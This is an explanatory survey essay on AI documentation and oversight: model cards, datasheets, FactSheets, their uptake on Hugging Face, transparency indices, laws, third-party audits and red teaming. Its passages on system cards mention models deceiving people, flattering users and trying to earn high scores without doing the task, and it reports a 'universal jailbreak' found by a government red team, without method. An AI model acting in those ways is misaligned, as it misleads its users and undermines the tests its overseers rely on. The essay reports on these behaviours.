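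One of the paper's best ideas is in the section on factors, where the developer lists the factors that probably matter and those the tests covered, and explains any difference. Customers can then see gaps in the testing from the card. The section on training data is much weaker. A developer can satisfy it with a short description, because Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies may treat these data as confidential.

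The list of uses to avoid was inspired by warning labels on food and toys, and by similar disclaimers in electronics. One example in the paper warns that a model is not for passages shorter than 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper cites crash tests and clinical trials as reasons to report results by group. In 1998, the FDA began to require a breakdown of clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

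Model cards draw less on TRIPOD, a checklist of what medical researchers should report when they publish a model that predicts, for example, a patient's risk of disease. Mitchell and colleagues mention it once, as something similar, and do not name any item they took from it. A medical journal can enforce the checklist by refusing a study that ignores it, but nobody in 2018 could stop a company from releasing a model without a card.

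#### Why an average can mislead

Disaggregated evaluation, the breakdown of results by group, is the main technical demand of the model card. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 cases, 900 from one group of people and 100 from another:

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

A card that gave only the overall error rate of 6% would describe the larger group fairly well but leave out that the error rate is six times as high for the smaller group. The overall rate also depends on each group's share of the test data. If the two groups were equally large, the same model would have an overall error rate of 14%.

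Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues cite Emma DeGraffenreid's failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which claimed that the company discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges pointed out that General Motors hired many women and many Black people, but the women were White secretaries and the Black employees were men who worked in the factories. Separate figures for women and for Black people would both have looked acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for "intersectional" results, which cover combinations such as older women or darker-skinned men.

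Groups soon become too small for precise error rates. With only 100 cases, an error rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 33%. Two genders, three age bands and six skin types make 36 combinations, so 1,000 test cases would leave fewer than 28 for each on average. The paper recommends that developers show this uncertainty in their results, but notes that test sets suitable for such comparisons were still uncommon.

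#### The smile detector

One of the two sample cards covers a smile detector trained on CelebA photographs. The card reports results by age and gender, with error rates between 4% and 14%. The researchers also expected skin type to matter, but CelebA has no labels for it, and the card lists this gap. The people who labelled the photographs looked only at the shape of the face, so the card warns against using the detector to judge emotions.

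The card uses four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the detector labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong. The detector's false negative rate was higher for men than for women, and its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group.

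This last result does not necessarily mean that the detector is worse at recognising smiles in older men. Suppose it catches 90% of smiles and mistakes 10% of unsmiling faces for smiling in every group. Among 100 photographs of younger women, 60 of whom are smiling, it labels 54 smiling faces correctly and 4 unsmiling faces as smiling, so about 7% of its "smiling" labels are wrong. Among 100 photographs of older men, 30 of whom are smiling, the figures are 27 and 7, so about 21% are wrong. The error is higher only because fewer of the older men are smiling. Mitchell and colleagues suggested further training on images of older men, which may help, but a high false discovery rate alone cannot show that it would. This is a good reason to put all four rates on the card.

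#### The toxicity detector

The other sample card describes part of Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Testers put different identity words into the same template sentences and compared the results. The first version performed badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". By the fifth version, results were much more even across identity words.

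Mitchell and colleagues rightly conclude that developers should update a card with every release. They also suggest that a card at launch might have helped the team find the problem sooner. This is possible, but the example cannot confirm it, because users had already complained about the first version and the testers knew what to look for. Without those complaints, a developer might have tested other words. The card includes a warning that the template sentences cover only a small set of specific comments, so the improvement may be smaller on real comments.

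### FactSheets

A customer of an online AI service may never see the models inside it. A service that translates speech, for example, may use one model to transcribe the words, another to translate them and a third to turn the translation into speech. A mistake in the transcription will spoil the translation, even if the translation model did well on its own tests. Arnold and colleagues therefore wanted the supplier to describe the service as a whole. They also noted that buyers are often software developers who know little about evaluating models.

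The questions fall into five groups: purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage. Safety includes fairness and what happens when new data no longer resemble the training data. Lineage is the history of the service, such as which data went into it and when the supplier last retrained its models. Some questions go further than those on a model card. For instance, the supplier has to state whether any third party has tested the service and whether people harmed by its mistakes have any remedy.

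A supplier filling in a FactSheet may answer "Proprietary" to keep something confidential. Arnold and colleagues thought that a company with a secret algorithm should at least name its general type and explain some sample outputs, but nothing requires it to.

The sample FactSheet describes a service from an invented company that checks fingerprints for electronic door locks. When the system is set to wrongly reject people as often as it wrongly accepts them, both error rates are 3.7%. Allowing no false matches in the test means rejecting 12.4% of genuine attempts. No third party has tested the service, although anyone with access could.

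The answers on safety are more troubling. The company expects the system to work less well for children and for people with a history of manual labour, and offers no remedy to anyone it fails. On fairness, it reports finding no systematic differences when it tested the service on its own employees and other office workers in the building. Office workers are unlikely to have worn fingerprints, so both answers can be true, but a buyer who reads only the one about fairness will get the wrong impression. When asked how it monitors the service for declining performance, the company answers "Proprietary", although a buyer would badly need to know.

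Arnold and colleagues wanted suppliers to treat FactSheets as permanent records. A supplier could add new test results but not delete old ones, and any change to the service would require a new version. They hoped that software would eventually fill in nearly everything, which is the opposite of the datasheet's approach. Automation makes sense for a document that mainly informs buyers, because a program that records every test makes it harder for a company to leave out bad results. But such a program would have recorded the fingerprint company's test on office workers without flagging that the test left people out.

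In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, IBM researchers Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) reported on nearly two dozen models, for tasks from weather forecasting to translation, and concluded that "one size does not fit all". A regulator and a business manager, for example, need different facts about the same model. In their method, a team interviews the people who will read and write the FactSheet, then designs a template around their needs. Several people fill in the template, ideally including a validator who did not build the model and may test it on different data. A FactSheet of this kind is probably more useful inside one company than to a customer comparing two suppliers, because each supplier may have answered different questions.

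### What electronics and medicine have that these documents lack

The first draft of the datasheets paper noted that nearly all datasheets for hardware components include a minimum set of tests. No hardware builder would buy a part without a datasheet. By contrast, Mitchell and colleagues found no standard stress tests for machine-learning models, and Arnold and colleagues found that developers did not even agree on how to estimate an error rate. If two companies each advertise a smile detector with a 5% error rate, one may have tested it on posed portraits and the other on blurred party photographs.

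Such tests are harder to design for datasets than for capacitors, because a capacitor does a narrow job and people can use one set of photographs for many purposes. A collection of Norwegian faces might be fine for a Norwegian photo booth but useless for a border-control system. An industry standard would have to cover particular uses, and Arnold and colleagues expected the right list of questions to differ between fields.

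None of the three documents requires outside review of the kind clinical trials have. Gebru and colleagues thought the nearest legal equivalent was the EU's data protection law, but that law concerns people's control over their personal data and does not require anyone to approve a dataset. Mitchell and colleagues say a developer should publish a card only after a careful review has found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweigh the risks, but they do not specify who should carry out the review.

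Arnold and colleagues argued that the industry could avoid compulsory third-party tests, which they considered a heavy burden, if standards defined each measurement exactly enough for customers to repeat it. This conflicts with their statement that many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate AI services. Such a business would have to pay a third party to repeat the test. Arnold and colleagues did expect outside certification to follow eventually for the most dangerous uses.

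The three proposals therefore adopted the format of the component datasheet without the shared tests that support it, and cited medicine mainly to argue for asking better questions. Those questions are still useful because they can alert a buyer to a gap they hadn't considered, such as a model that nobody tested on dark skin.

### Can a reader check what the developer wrote?

The main objection to all three documents, which their designers recognised, is that the people who write them have a stake in the impression the documents give. The 2020 version of the datasheets paper acknowledges that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or that the data measure what they should. The 2021 version drops that statement from its list of aims. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever wrote it, and they doubted that cards could soon be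 standardised well enough to prevent misleading results. They recommended using cards alongside other checks, such as third-party audits.

The objection is more serious for some claims than for others. Anyone with access to a model and suitable test data can check an error rate, but claims about training are much harder to check. *ExclaveFL* (2024) points out that outsiders cannot verify them at all if they can only use the model through an online interface. If the model is open, they could try to repeat the training, but this may cost too much. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's reputation. Other claims are too vague for anyone to test. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, criticise warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" when the developer does not explain how anyone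 tested for this or what they saw.

Engineers have proposed several ways to check a company's figures without having to trust the company. *Compliance Cards* (2024) describes a service from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, that runs the tests on its own servers and signs the results. It also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that would let a company prove how accurate its model is without revealing the model, though the proofs can be slow. *Laminator* (2024) proposes cards whose claims are backed by special hardware that certifies the computation. These methods could stop a company from inventing its figures, but they would not have helped with the fingerprint service, where the figures may be accurate and the mistake was in the choice of people to test.

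Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets are for reflection and communication. Reflection is a good reason to write one, because if a question about consent makes a team change its plans, the datasheet has helped even if no outsider ever checks the answer. But when they published the proposal, they could only hope that datasheets would have this effect. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, wrote that nobody yet knew how engineers would use such tools, or whether the tools would help them find ethical problems in their data.

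The reply works less well for communication, because a customer who chooses a dataset based on its datasheet needs the answers to be true. An honest datasheet will help that customer a great deal, but a polished one from a careless or dishonest creator could do more harm than none. Even then, someone can later prove a written claim wrong. If the fingerprint company had published nothing, a customer whose warehouse staff could not open the doors would have had no test or statement to cite against it.

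## How widely and how fully model cards and datasheets are written

Most of the evidence on the use of model cards and datasheets comes from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Each model has its own page, where any description the developer uploads appears under the label "Model card". Hugging Face provides a template and training materials but does not check the text before it goes online. The shared label makes cards easy to count, but without checks almost any text qualifies as one, and the shortest card in a 2025 survey was 11 characters long.

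### How many models have a card

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) counted the cards of every model on the platform in July 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) made a similar count in October 2022. The largest survey is in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025).

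| Count | Models | With a card | Without a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, July 2022 | 55,280 | 21,902 (39.6%) | 33,378 (60.4%) |
| Liang and colleagues, October 2022 | 74,970 | 32,111 (42.8%) | 42,859 (57.2%) |
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | 1.86 million | 1,247,149 (67.0%) | about 613,000 (33.0%) |

The two counts from 2022 are close, and the small gap between them has ordinary causes. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues left out empty cards, and the platform grew by more than a third in the three months between the counts. (Liang and colleagues also give a figure of 44.2%, which does not fit their own totals.)

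Some of the rise to 67% by 2025 probably comes from software rather than more conscientious developers. Developers now make many models by further training existing ones, and some of the tools they use write a card automatically. Laufer and colleagues found the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the cards of about 30% of models derived from others. Because the platform grew so fast, the number of models without a card rose about fourteenfold even as their share fell.

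Most cards are short. The median in 2025 was 238 words, or about half a page, while the original proposal was for one or two pages. (The average was 436 words, but a few enormous cards inflate it, including one of about 2.8 million words.) A derived model's card is on average about half as long as that of the model it came from. A short card may be enough if the reader can look up the original, but further training can change how a model behaves, and then the test results on the original card may no longer apply.

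These figures understate how often users find a card, because downloads are concentrated on a small number of models. In October 2022, the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that 498 had a card. Someone who picks a popular model will almost certainly find a card, so the card's contents matter more than whether it exists.

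### What developers fill in and what they skip

Liang and colleagues wrote a program that searched all 32,111 cards for words typical of each section:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers describe how they trained a model, but few describe how well it works or when it fails. Even among the 100 most popular models, fewer than half had an evaluation section. Developers who reported test results tended to give one average for the whole test set, so disaggregated evaluation is still uncommon in model cards.

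Over time, developers became more likely to fill in the sections on training and environmental impact and less likely to fill in the others. Software apparently generated about 85% of the environmental sections, using a standard text with an estimate of carbon emissions from training. Arnold and colleagues hoped that automation would get facts on record, and this supports that hope, at least for facts that a program can measure.

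Keyword searches are crude, but Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 cards themselves and compared them with the original format. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. About half had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all the cards sampled had the heading with nothing under it. One model in the collection writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president, and its card has no section on ethics or caveats. The 0.3% probably understates how many developers thought about ethics, since some may have discussed bias under another heading.

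Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, used 22 yes-or-no questions to check whether topics appeared anywhere in each of 132 documents. Of the 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, only one discussed ethics or bias. The 28 cards from companies did better than the other sources on half of the questions.

The quality of company model cards can vary a lot, even within one company. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images, is one of the best. It warns that the model may miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and anything in dark surroundings, which is useful to a customer who wants to install cameras in a car park. By contrast, a Salesforce card dealt with ethics by stating that the company had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. That is a weak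 safeguard, because other data, such as a postcode, can reveal the same characteristics. Another Salesforce card, for a text generator, described outside review before release and detailed steps against misuse.

Popular models tend to have longer and fuller cards than the average model, but documentation does not appear to keep improving with popularity. Among their 500 models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between the number of downloads and the number of safety-related terms in a card. Bhat and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between the top 100 models and the next 270. It seems that a model needs some sort of card to become popular, or that popular models come from organisations that write cards anyway, but thorough cards do not seem to attract more users than thin ones.

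The developer's habits seem to matter more than demand does. Cards from Google and Meta contained many safety-related terms, while those for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, contained few. Of the 500 models, 75.2% had at least one such term, though a keyword count cannot distinguish a serious test from a disclaimer. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Chae and colleagues also point out that developers often train a model partly on the output of another company's model and rarely disclose this in a standard way. Users therefore cannot tell whether the model inherited its safety behaviour or its faults from another model.

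Model cards are hard to compare even when they contain the relevant information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different names.

Appel (2025) reviewed the research in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and gives the effort of writing as an important reason developers leave so much out. That effort may not be the whole explanation, because a Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed cards for other people's models needed only about 40 minutes for each. Testing a model on different groups of people takes far longer than writing up the results, and a developer who has not done the tests has no results to report.

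### Datasets

Hugging Face also has "dataset cards", which are similar to datasheets but shorter. The template has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. It includes a heading for personal and sensitive information but none for consent, which was one of the main concerns of Gebru and colleagues.

In July 2022, 71.5% of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face had no card. By March 2023 the platform had 24,065 datasets, and *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found a card file for 58.2% of them. Nearly half of these files were empty, so only 30.9% of datasets had a card with any content.

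As with models, people mostly used documented datasets, which accounted for 95% of downloads. Among datasets with a card, Yang and colleagues found that 86% of the 100 most popular had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the popular datasets' cards, only 2.1% of the text was in the section on considerations for use, which covers bias, social impact and other limitations.

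Dataset cards most often omit the information that would be most useful. In a sample of 321 cards, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that 18% identified who had produced the source data and 12% identified who had labelled it. Only 41% gave the licence, which a company needs to know whether it may legally use the data.

### From model cards to system cards

AI companies began using model cards soon after they were proposed. Google published its first public ones in November 2019, for its cloud services that detect faces and objects. OpenAI wrote one for its text generator GPT-2 at about the same time and another for GPT-3 in 2020. IBM built FactSheets into the software it sells to companies for managing their models. Microsoft writes "transparency notes", which explain to customers how an AI service works and where it may perform badly.

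As models became more general, the largest developers moved to system cards, which cover a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is more than 200.

The contents have changed as much as the length. The original model card was meant to report how often a model makes mistakes, for which people and in which conditions, whereas a system card is mainly about whether a model could do serious damage. According to Mamirov and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 covers risks from letting the model act on its own, simulated cyberattacks, and attempts by the model to earn a high score without doing the task properly. It also includes studies of the model's inner workings and of its possible welfare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers biological risks,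 deception, flattery of users and test attacks by several outside organisations.

These are sensible topics for a model that can write software and answer questions about chemistry. A chatbot also has too many uses for a developer to list an error rate for each. But the older questions still matter to a company that wants to use a chatbot to sort job applications, and a system card may include little about them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of leading models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, including fairness. System cards also usually describe the training data only in general terms. A 200-page document can be much more informative than a two-page one, but a customer can't read it quickly before choosing a model.

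Until recently, companies could also decide when to publish a card, or whether to publish one at all. In 2025 several were late:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company described the first release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it did not need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable.
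- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

A late model card can inform later customers and researchers, but it cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model at launch. Another weakness of voluntary documentation is that the company that would have to write the card decides which models need one, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4.1 without one.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

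A team based mainly at Stanford University has scored AI companies on their openness since 2023, using the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company gets a point for each of the index's 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover much more than a model card does, including the making of a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release.

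*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent edition, gave 13 companies an average score of 40.7. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

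Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They published test results more readily, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This omission is serious because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

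The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and it fell in 2025 partly because some companies disclosed less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. However, the researchers also changed the test. They made several indicators stricter, added new ones and scored new companies, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

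In 2024 all 14 companies submitted their own reports, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information for six of the 13, including Mistral and Anthropic. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. A company that declines to take part is arguably less transparent, but its score can fall even if it still publishes everything it used to. The 17-point fall therefore shows that transparency declined, but not by how much.

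Another scoring exercise from December 2025 gave very different results. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search for public documentation of 50 AI models and judge it by majority vote, at a total cost of less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored about 80%, whereas xAI shared last place in the Stanford index. Much of the difference is probably due to what each score rewards. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks for safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's documents cover, and only 15% for information about data.

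Their scores also deserve less trust. The paper describes a scheme with 23 items, but its table lists 36, and it reports no comparison of the language models' verdicts with those of human experts. Its findings about missing documentation are more useful. The 50 models could earn 4 points each for documenting deceptive behaviour, and together they lost 148 of the 200 points. So even under a generous scheme, most developers published little or nothing on whether their models deceive people.

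### Documentation as a legal duty

The EU AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk systems to write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. The required contents closely resemble the 2018 proposals. They include the system's intended purpose, its foreseeable risks and its accuracy for specific groups of people, which makes disaggregated evaluation a legal duty. The Act uses the word "datasheets" for the description of training data, which must cover where the data came from and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them. Authorities can demand to see this documentation, but companies do not have to publish all of it. The main gain over a voluntary card is that a false or missing answer can have legal consequences. The documentation duty has been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

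Makers of general-purpose models already have duties under EU rules, and can follow a voluntary code of practice that includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's design, its permitted uses, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Some answers are for companies that build products on the model, and others are only for regulators, who receive them on request. The public gets a separate summary of the training data. Makers of free, open-source models do not have to supply most of this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

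Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on transparency than those that had not. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, so this does not show that the code made them more open. Most of the difference came from topics such as usage policies, not from training data, which companies guard most closely.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, addresses late cards by requiring developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new model. A system card can serve as that report. But Chae and colleagues point out that the law, like the EU's strictest rules, applies only above a threshold of computing power used in training. Most models on Hugging Face fall far below that threshold.

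The US health-care rule is closer to the original model card. Since January 2025, makers of certified electronic health-record software have had to give users information about any predictive model they supply with it, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The rule lists 31 items, including intended use, uses to avoid, training data, fairness tests and how often the developer updates the model. It sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer can comply by honestly describing a poor model. Hospitals still benefit, because they can ask why an item is blank before they rely on the software. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements as part of wider cuts to its health software rules.

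### Do cards change what people do?

The best evidence on users comes from an experiment by Liang and colleagues. They chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

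They added the cards in two batches, with different results. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 48%. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, no better than the 2.4% rise for the models without new cards. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the two uploads were only a week apart, the holiday fell in the three weeks after both, and the comparison models went through it too.

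Even a clear increase in downloads would be weak evidence that cards help people choose models well. Downloads may rise because a card explains how to install a model. A good card should also persuade some people not to use a model, which would lower downloads. For example, a school might reject a face detector after learning from the card that it works badly on children. The experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better choice.

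Bhat and colleagues tested DocML, a tool that shows the sections of a model card next to a developer's code and marks any that are empty. They recruited 16 people with experience of building models, gave the tool to eight chosen at random, and asked everyone to improve a flawed card. Three of the eight with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of data on race. None of the other eight did, although the researchers had told them about model cards too.

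This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If three of the 16 people were going to mention ethics anyway, all three would land in the group with the tool one time in ten by chance. The tool did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three errors in the card, and the group with the tool made nine corrections, compared with ten in the other group. The session lasted about an hour, so it cannot show whether developers would keep paying attention to the prompts after months of use, or whether they would change the model as well as the card.

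There is better evidence that outside pressure can change what companies disclose. When the Stanford team asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal procedures to prepare it. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for about half of their points. Some of the new information was easy to give, such as confirmation that a company had not used human labour to create its training data. But several companies also revealed how much computing power they had used, which they had previously chosen not to disclose.

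## Third-party audits: from the 2020 proposal to legal duties

Most readers of a model card cannot check it and have to trust the company. A third-party auditor can check it for them if the auditor is independent and sees enough of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed such audits for AI in April 2020, in a report with 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes. Miles Brundage, the first author, worked at OpenAI at the time.

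### Ten ways to check a company's claims

The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, with 35 listed participants. The organisers had meant to write about trust in AI development in general, but in response to reviewers' comments they concentrated on "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to count against them. An auditor can check a company's promise to follow its published rules on the use of data, but a promise to act in society's interests, which is also in the report's list of typical claims, is much too vague to check.

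Brundage and colleagues worried that companies would cut corners to get ahead of competitors if nobody could check their claims. A careful company gains little from its caution when customers cannot tell it apart from a careless one that makes the same promises. The report contains ten recommendations in three groups:

- Institutions: research how to run and fund third-party audits, attack one's own systems with red teams, pay outsiders who find faults, and share information about AI incidents.
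- Software: set requirements for audit trails, study why models produce the outputs they do, and use training methods that protect private data.
- Hardware: develop security features for AI chips, measure precisely how much computing power one project uses, and give academics enough computing power to test companies' results.

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers run red-team exercises and pilot bounties. For third-party audits, they recommended only that a coalition set up a task force to research the options.

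*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), by twelve of the 2020 authors, updated the argument for the journal *Science*. It kept seven of the ten ideas and dropped the three on hardware. It did not mention a task force, but it was firmer that an audit needs auditors whom people trust and real consequences for a company that fails.

### What an auditor would do, and who would pay

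Companies have good reasons to withhold trade secrets, users' personal data and details that could help someone misuse a model, but a company can also cite these reasons to avoid scrutiny. In finance, an auditor solves this problem by reading invoices that investors do not see, under a duty of confidentiality, and then telling investors whether the company's accounts are accurate. Avin and colleagues added that an AI auditor may sometimes not need to see the private data. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique, lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data.

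Brundage and colleagues listed four forms that auditing could take:

1. An independent body audits companies, and the government gives it power to police and punish them.
2. Government agencies do all the auditing themselves.
3. One or more private expert organisations do it.
4. The company audits itself and publishes some of the results.

The fourth option is an internal audit that is made public, so it does not solve the problem that prompted the proposal. Only the first option is described as including a power to punish. The report left the choice to a task force, so it did not settle whether audits would be enforceable inspections or advisory reviews.

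"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" also left open whether the audited companies, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers would pay for audits. If the audited company pays, an auditor who writes a critical report may lose a client. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that reputation helps keep financial auditors honest, because firms prefer auditors with credibility. But reputation is not always enough, since the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002 involved one of the most reputable audit firms in the world. Brundage and colleagues also considered licensing auditors, but they doubted that one licence could cover a field as varied as AI and suggested narrower ones.

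Another idea was a "regulatory market", in which the government sets a required outcome, such as a certain level of safety, and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight. Private auditing was still meant to complement government regulation, not replace it.

#### The assurance case

The most technical thing the report borrowed was the assurance case, a wider form of the safety case that can also cover properties such as security or reliability. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence write these cases, often in a format called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The argument is the step that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the smile-detecting photo booth, part of an assurance case might look like this:

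- Claim: the detector misses no more than 10% of the smiles of customers over 45.
- Evidence: it missed 8% of smiles in test photographs of celebrities over 45.
- Argument: the test photographs are similar enough to photographs from the booth for the error rate to carry over.

The argument is the weak part, because celebrities pose for professional photographers in good light. A company could report the 8% in a model card without mentioning the assumption behind this argument, but in an assurance case it has to write the assumption down, and an auditor can ask for tests in a real booth. Assurance cases can also include many kinds of evidence, which suits a field without agreed tests.

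Brundage and colleagues noted, however, that in industries that already use assurance cases, the cases are usually challenged and reviewed independently as part of a regulatory process, and that a regulator may refuse a safety certificate if the argument is unconvincing. Without independent challenge, a company can write a persuasive case for a launch it has already decided on.

#### Red teaming

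Companies adopted red teaming more fully than any other recommendation. In 2020 a growing number of AI laboratories had red teams, but their methods were at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues hoped for a professional community that would share methods across companies, and Avin and colleagues suggested that an independent body could do the work. By 2026 the leading companies routinely let outsiders attack their models before release. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and after six hours its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A red team can find weaknesses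 but cannot rule out others, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

### Gender Shades: an audit without permission

The best-known third-party audit of AI is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-classifying programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They needed no private information, because any customer could use the programs. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that the test would include enough women and enough people with dark skin. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding two companies, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

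| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had tested before, did about as badly as the others had at first. This is fairly good evidence that a public audit can make companies fix a product, even when the auditor has no legal power. It isn't proof, because Amazon and Kairos may also have been improving before they were tested. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so some of the gain may not carry over to other photographs.

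The method worked because Buolamwini and Gebru could assemble their own photographs and knew the correct answer for each one. An outsider cannot easily do the same with software that ranks job applicants, because only employers and vendors can run it and nobody knows for certain which applicants deserved an interview.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, the law took effect in January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

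The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30% ÷ 45%, or about 0.67. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that warrants a closer look, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8, this tool would have to pass 36 women.

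Local Law 144 does not require any particular ratio. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law does not oblige an employer to act on a disparity. The employer in this example could publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool. But other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figure could help a rejected candidate sue. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer with a bad result may find it cheaper not to publish.

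#### How many employers complied

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both.

The study cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers for which it found no audit broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 45% is therefore exempt, even if a competitor with the same software is not. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not. Wright and colleagues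 use the term "null compliance" for cases where an audit is missing and outsiders cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, had no such tool or judged itself exempt.

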